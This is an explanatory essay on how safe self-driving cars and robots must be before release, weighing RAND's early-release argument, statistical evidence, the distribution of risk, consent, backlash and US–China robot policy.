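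RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might eventually save lives if developers used early release to improve them quickly.

Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, when RAND published the model. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

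### Which assumptions matter most?

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on improvement after release. It assumes that 40,000 people a year would die in crashes without automated cars, and that the cars' share of traffic grows steadily to 80 per cent over the periods in RAND's two scenarios.

| Policy | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
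| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 430,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement | 96,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% more dangerous, improving to 90% safer by 2035 | 830,000 |

The first two results are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but the ratio between them is almost the same. If the cars never improve, waiting saves more than four times as many lives as early release. Early release saves more lives only if the cars become at least 46 per cent safer by 2035.

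By contrast, safety at release hardly affects the total, because so few people own the cars at first. Cars that start out 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers would cause about 30 extra deaths in their first 18 months, then begin to save lives. This is why RAND's bolder suggestion isn't absurd, but the public would have to accept those deaths in return for an improvement that nobody can guarantee.

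Two other assumptions matter. The first is that cars already on the road will receive the improvements. Otherwise, early buyers will keep driving the worst version for years. The second is that people won't travel much more when travel becomes easier. If cars are 10 per cent safer per mile but people travel 12 per cent more miles, deaths go up slightly.

### Can anyone tell when a car is slightly safer?

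Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety before people used it widely. This is a serious problem for their preferred threshold, because a small improvement is harder to demonstrate than a large one.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the American death rate as about one per 74 million miles. A fleet with a death rate 10 per cent lower would have to drive roughly 20 billion miles to show that the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. A fleet with a rate 90 per cent lower could show an improvement within a few hundred million miles. A regulator that required a 10 per cent improvement would therefore need far more evidence than one that required 90 per cent.

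The comparison with human drivers can also be off by more than 10 per cent. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. Koopman and Widen also describe a *risk subsidy*, in which a maker adds automatic emergency braking to a car, then adds self-driving software that makes it more dangerous. The car may still be safer than the average vehicle, which is older and lacks automatic braking, so the maker can claim that its software saves lives when only the braking does.

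A fleet could demonstrate a safety improvement in far fewer miles by counting injuries instead of deaths, much as Bishop proposed counting crashes. On the roads where Waymo's taxis operate, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet could demonstrate a 10 per cent reduction within about 70 million miles. The weakness of this method is that a fleet can fail all at once, unlike human drivers. A faulty update or a power cut that darkens the traffic lights could cause a cluster of severe crashes that nobody would have expected from the fleet's record of minor ones.

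Koopman and Widen therefore want makers to follow the industry's own safety standards as well as accumulate driving miles. These standards require makers to analyse and reduce hazards but don't prescribe a technology, so Koopman and Widen reject the common complaint that standards "stifle innovation".

Waymo (2025) published the criteria it uses to decide whether its cars are ready and offered them as a guide for industry standards. A company has a commercial interest in standards that resemble its existing practice, but outsiders can at least check criteria that are published.

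### Fewer deaths, but whose?

Even if total deaths fall, some people may be in more danger than before. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical in which automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would call that a success. In a less extreme example, passengers become perfectly safe while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall by almost half, but people who can't afford the cars face more danger.

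Early release also moves risk from future road users to present ones. In the simplified calculation, the 30 extra victims would die so that other people could be safer in the 2030s. A medical experiment on those terms would require the subjects' consent.

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, apply the ethics of medical research to road tests. A passenger can agree to the risk, but a company can't ask every pedestrian the car will pass. Emergency medicine has a similar problem with unconscious patients. American rules allow some research on them if a review board approves it and the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish enough information afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think a public authority's approval can play much the same role for road tests, but only if the authority knows what is happening. They would require companies to share detailed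 data on their test driving, particularly on crashes, near-crashes and occasions when the automation disengaged. Sharing the data would also give the public something in return for the risk and spare other companies from repeating dangerous tests.

Community consent still leaves out anyone who objects and is outvoted, but so do most public decisions about risk, including speed limits.

So far, the best evidence doesn't show the transfer of risk that Koopman fears. Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would have had. The figures are little help in judging the risk to smaller groups such as road workers or wheelchair users.

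Koopman proposes a separate minimum for each concern. On average, a car must be no more dangerous than a human driver, must not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, and must not drive in ways that would make a person lose their licence, among other conditions. Good results on one can't make up for failing another. Once a car meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to wait for perfection. Kalra and Groves also recommended a "middle ground", because release at just above the human average might be too permissive for the public. The two sides disagree more about the requirements for release than about waiting for perfection.

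### What if an early disaster delays everything?

Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life. The simplified calculation supports this concern. Early release saves fewer than 3,000 lives in its first five years, because few of the cars are on the road and they are only moderately safer. If a disaster in 2025 then led to a 20-year ban, and nearly perfect cars returned in 2045, the total saved by 2070 would fall to about 300,000, compared with 430,000 from waiting until 2040.

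The political risk of early release is therefore greatest in the years when it saves the fewest lives. A shorter ban would do less damage, and setbacks so far have mostly been local. Waymo, for example, kept expanding after Cruise's accident.

It is uncertain how safe the public wants the cars to be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study that found people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) blames part of the resistance on drivers' belief that they are better than average. That may be true, but Koopman's examples suggest that people also have sound reasons to object to certain crashes. If a car drives past a stopped school bus, parents learn something about its software that they couldn't learn from its average safety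 record.

### Does improvement need mass release?

Kalra and Groves thought large safety gains might be difficult to achieve before deployment. Waymo's record, which had grown to 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, is evidence against this. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo achieved its low rate of serious crashes in roughly one ten-thousandth of that distance, without first selling cars to millions of people.

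The testing did need public roads, because they produce situations nobody would have thought to put in a simulator. Goedicke and colleagues mention a test car that encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not carry over to snowy country lanes.

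This weakens the case for releasing cars that are only slightly safer, because a company can improve them in a small, supervised fleet. It also makes delay harder to justify once the evidence is good. In the simplified calculation, if cars were already 90 per cent safer, holding them back for another two years would lead to about 58,000 more deaths by 2070.

### Robots that replace safe work

The RAND argument starts from tens of thousands of deaths a year that better machines could prevent. There is usually no comparable death toll for a warehouse or home robot to reduce.

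If moving boxes kills one in 100,000 full-time workers a year, and each works 2,000 hours, that is one death per 200 million hours. American driving kills someone about once every 2.5 million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, which makes it about 80 times as deadly per hour. A warehouse robot could therefore prevent far fewer deaths per hour than a self-driving car, and it would have to cause far fewer to be safer than the workers it replaces.

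The robot's safety functions also have to be very reliable, or it could cause more deaths than it prevents. A function at the weak end of performance level d fails dangerously once in a million hours, or 200 times in 200 million. If even one of those 200 failures killed someone, the robot would have saved no lives overall. Most of the failures would harm nobody, because a person also has to be in the way. The number that harm someone depends on how close people work to the robot, which the maker has to measure for each use.

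Preventing injuries is a more promising argument for warehouse robots, since a robot that lifts heavy boxes could prevent back injuries among workers. The maker would have to weigh the injuries prevented against those from collisions, falls and repairs, and compare the robot with cheaper remedies such as a hoist.

People almost never die folding towels, so a home robot that does only that can't reduce deaths, however much it improves. People may still reasonably want one for comfort or independence, particularly if a disability makes housework difficult, but a buyer who accepts the risk for those benefits can't accept it on behalf of a visiting toddler. Consent is also a problem in workplace trials, because even if an employer informs and consults workers, those who fear losing their jobs aren't entirely free to refuse.

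The argument about learning transfers better. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises the view of Erikk Cass of iMerit that robots must learn from every unexpected situation, and that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the data systems this requires. iMerit is a supplier with a commercial interest in such systems. Even if Cass is right, robots can learn a great deal about handling boxes behind a fence, so it doesn't follow that they must learn beside people.

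### Where a robot can take the risk instead

The benefit is much clearer when the alternative is sending a person into danger. European law limits most radiation workers to 20 millisieverts a year. In a damaged reactor building with a dose rate of 100 millisieverts an hour, a worker would reach that limit in 12 minutes. A robot that completed only half its inspections could still spare people a lot of radiation, and nobody would be close enough to be hurt if it fell.

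After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, operators sent remote-controlled robots into the reactor buildings to measure radiation. One of them, Quince, got stuck in reactor building 2 when its cable failed, and the operators had to leave it there. This was failing fast with a tolerable loss, because they lost only a machine and learned how to manage the cable on the next one.

A robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors may save a rescuer from going in, and an unproven one is probably better than none. But if the robot also lifts rubble, a mistake could crush a survivor. A rescue team could reasonably use an unproven robot to search and still require better evidence before letting it lift anything.

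### Who is asking for speed?

Robot companies want to move their robots out of fenced areas soon. Koetsier expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months of October 2026, before the standards for them are ready. He also reports that Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X have large pre-orders, which give them a financial reason to avoid delay.

Certification took Veo two years, a delay that a large manufacturer can afford more easily than a start-up, and Sharif argues for redundant sensors partly on grounds of cost. But delaying a towel-folding robot by two years would mainly reduce its maker's revenue and deprive customers of a convenience, so the company can't use RAND's argument about lives. Koopman expects that society will eventually require carmakers to follow their own industry's safety standards, as other industries already do.

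Unions have also asked for a slower pace because of the effect on jobs. In September 2026, Britain's GMB union called for robotaxis to be introduced more slowly so that the country could plan for the effect on taxi and private hire drivers, according to *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026), which supports the technology. Better safety evidence wouldn't address this concern, because a perfectly safe robotaxi would still replace a driver. The same may prove true of warehouse robots.

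The US government's main concern is dependence on China. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here's why* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts China's share of the humanoid market at about 85 per cent and lists the FCC's reasons as cybersecurity, other security risks and vulnerable supply chains. Lawmakers from both parties also want to keep Chinese robots out of critical infrastructure. According to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026), they argue that China is repeating the strategy it used to dominate the drone market.

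In October, President Trump declared that robot imports threatened national security. Stan (2026), in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, reports that Trump ordered talks, that tariffs could follow after 180 days, and that the United States imports most of its factory robots. None of these reasons concerns the risk of a robot falling on someone, so an American humanoid can avoid the import ban without being any safer for people nearby.

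China is pursuing speed and standards together. Its draft plan for humanoid standards aims to have more than 200 companies promoting and applying them by 2028, 闫 reports. The plan undercuts the claim that a country must choose between writing standards and leading the market, though it doesn't make Chinese robots safe. The American import ban weakens that claim further, because if new Chinese humanoids can't enter the United States, American makers face less pressure to skip safety work at home, although they still have to compete with Chinese companies abroad.
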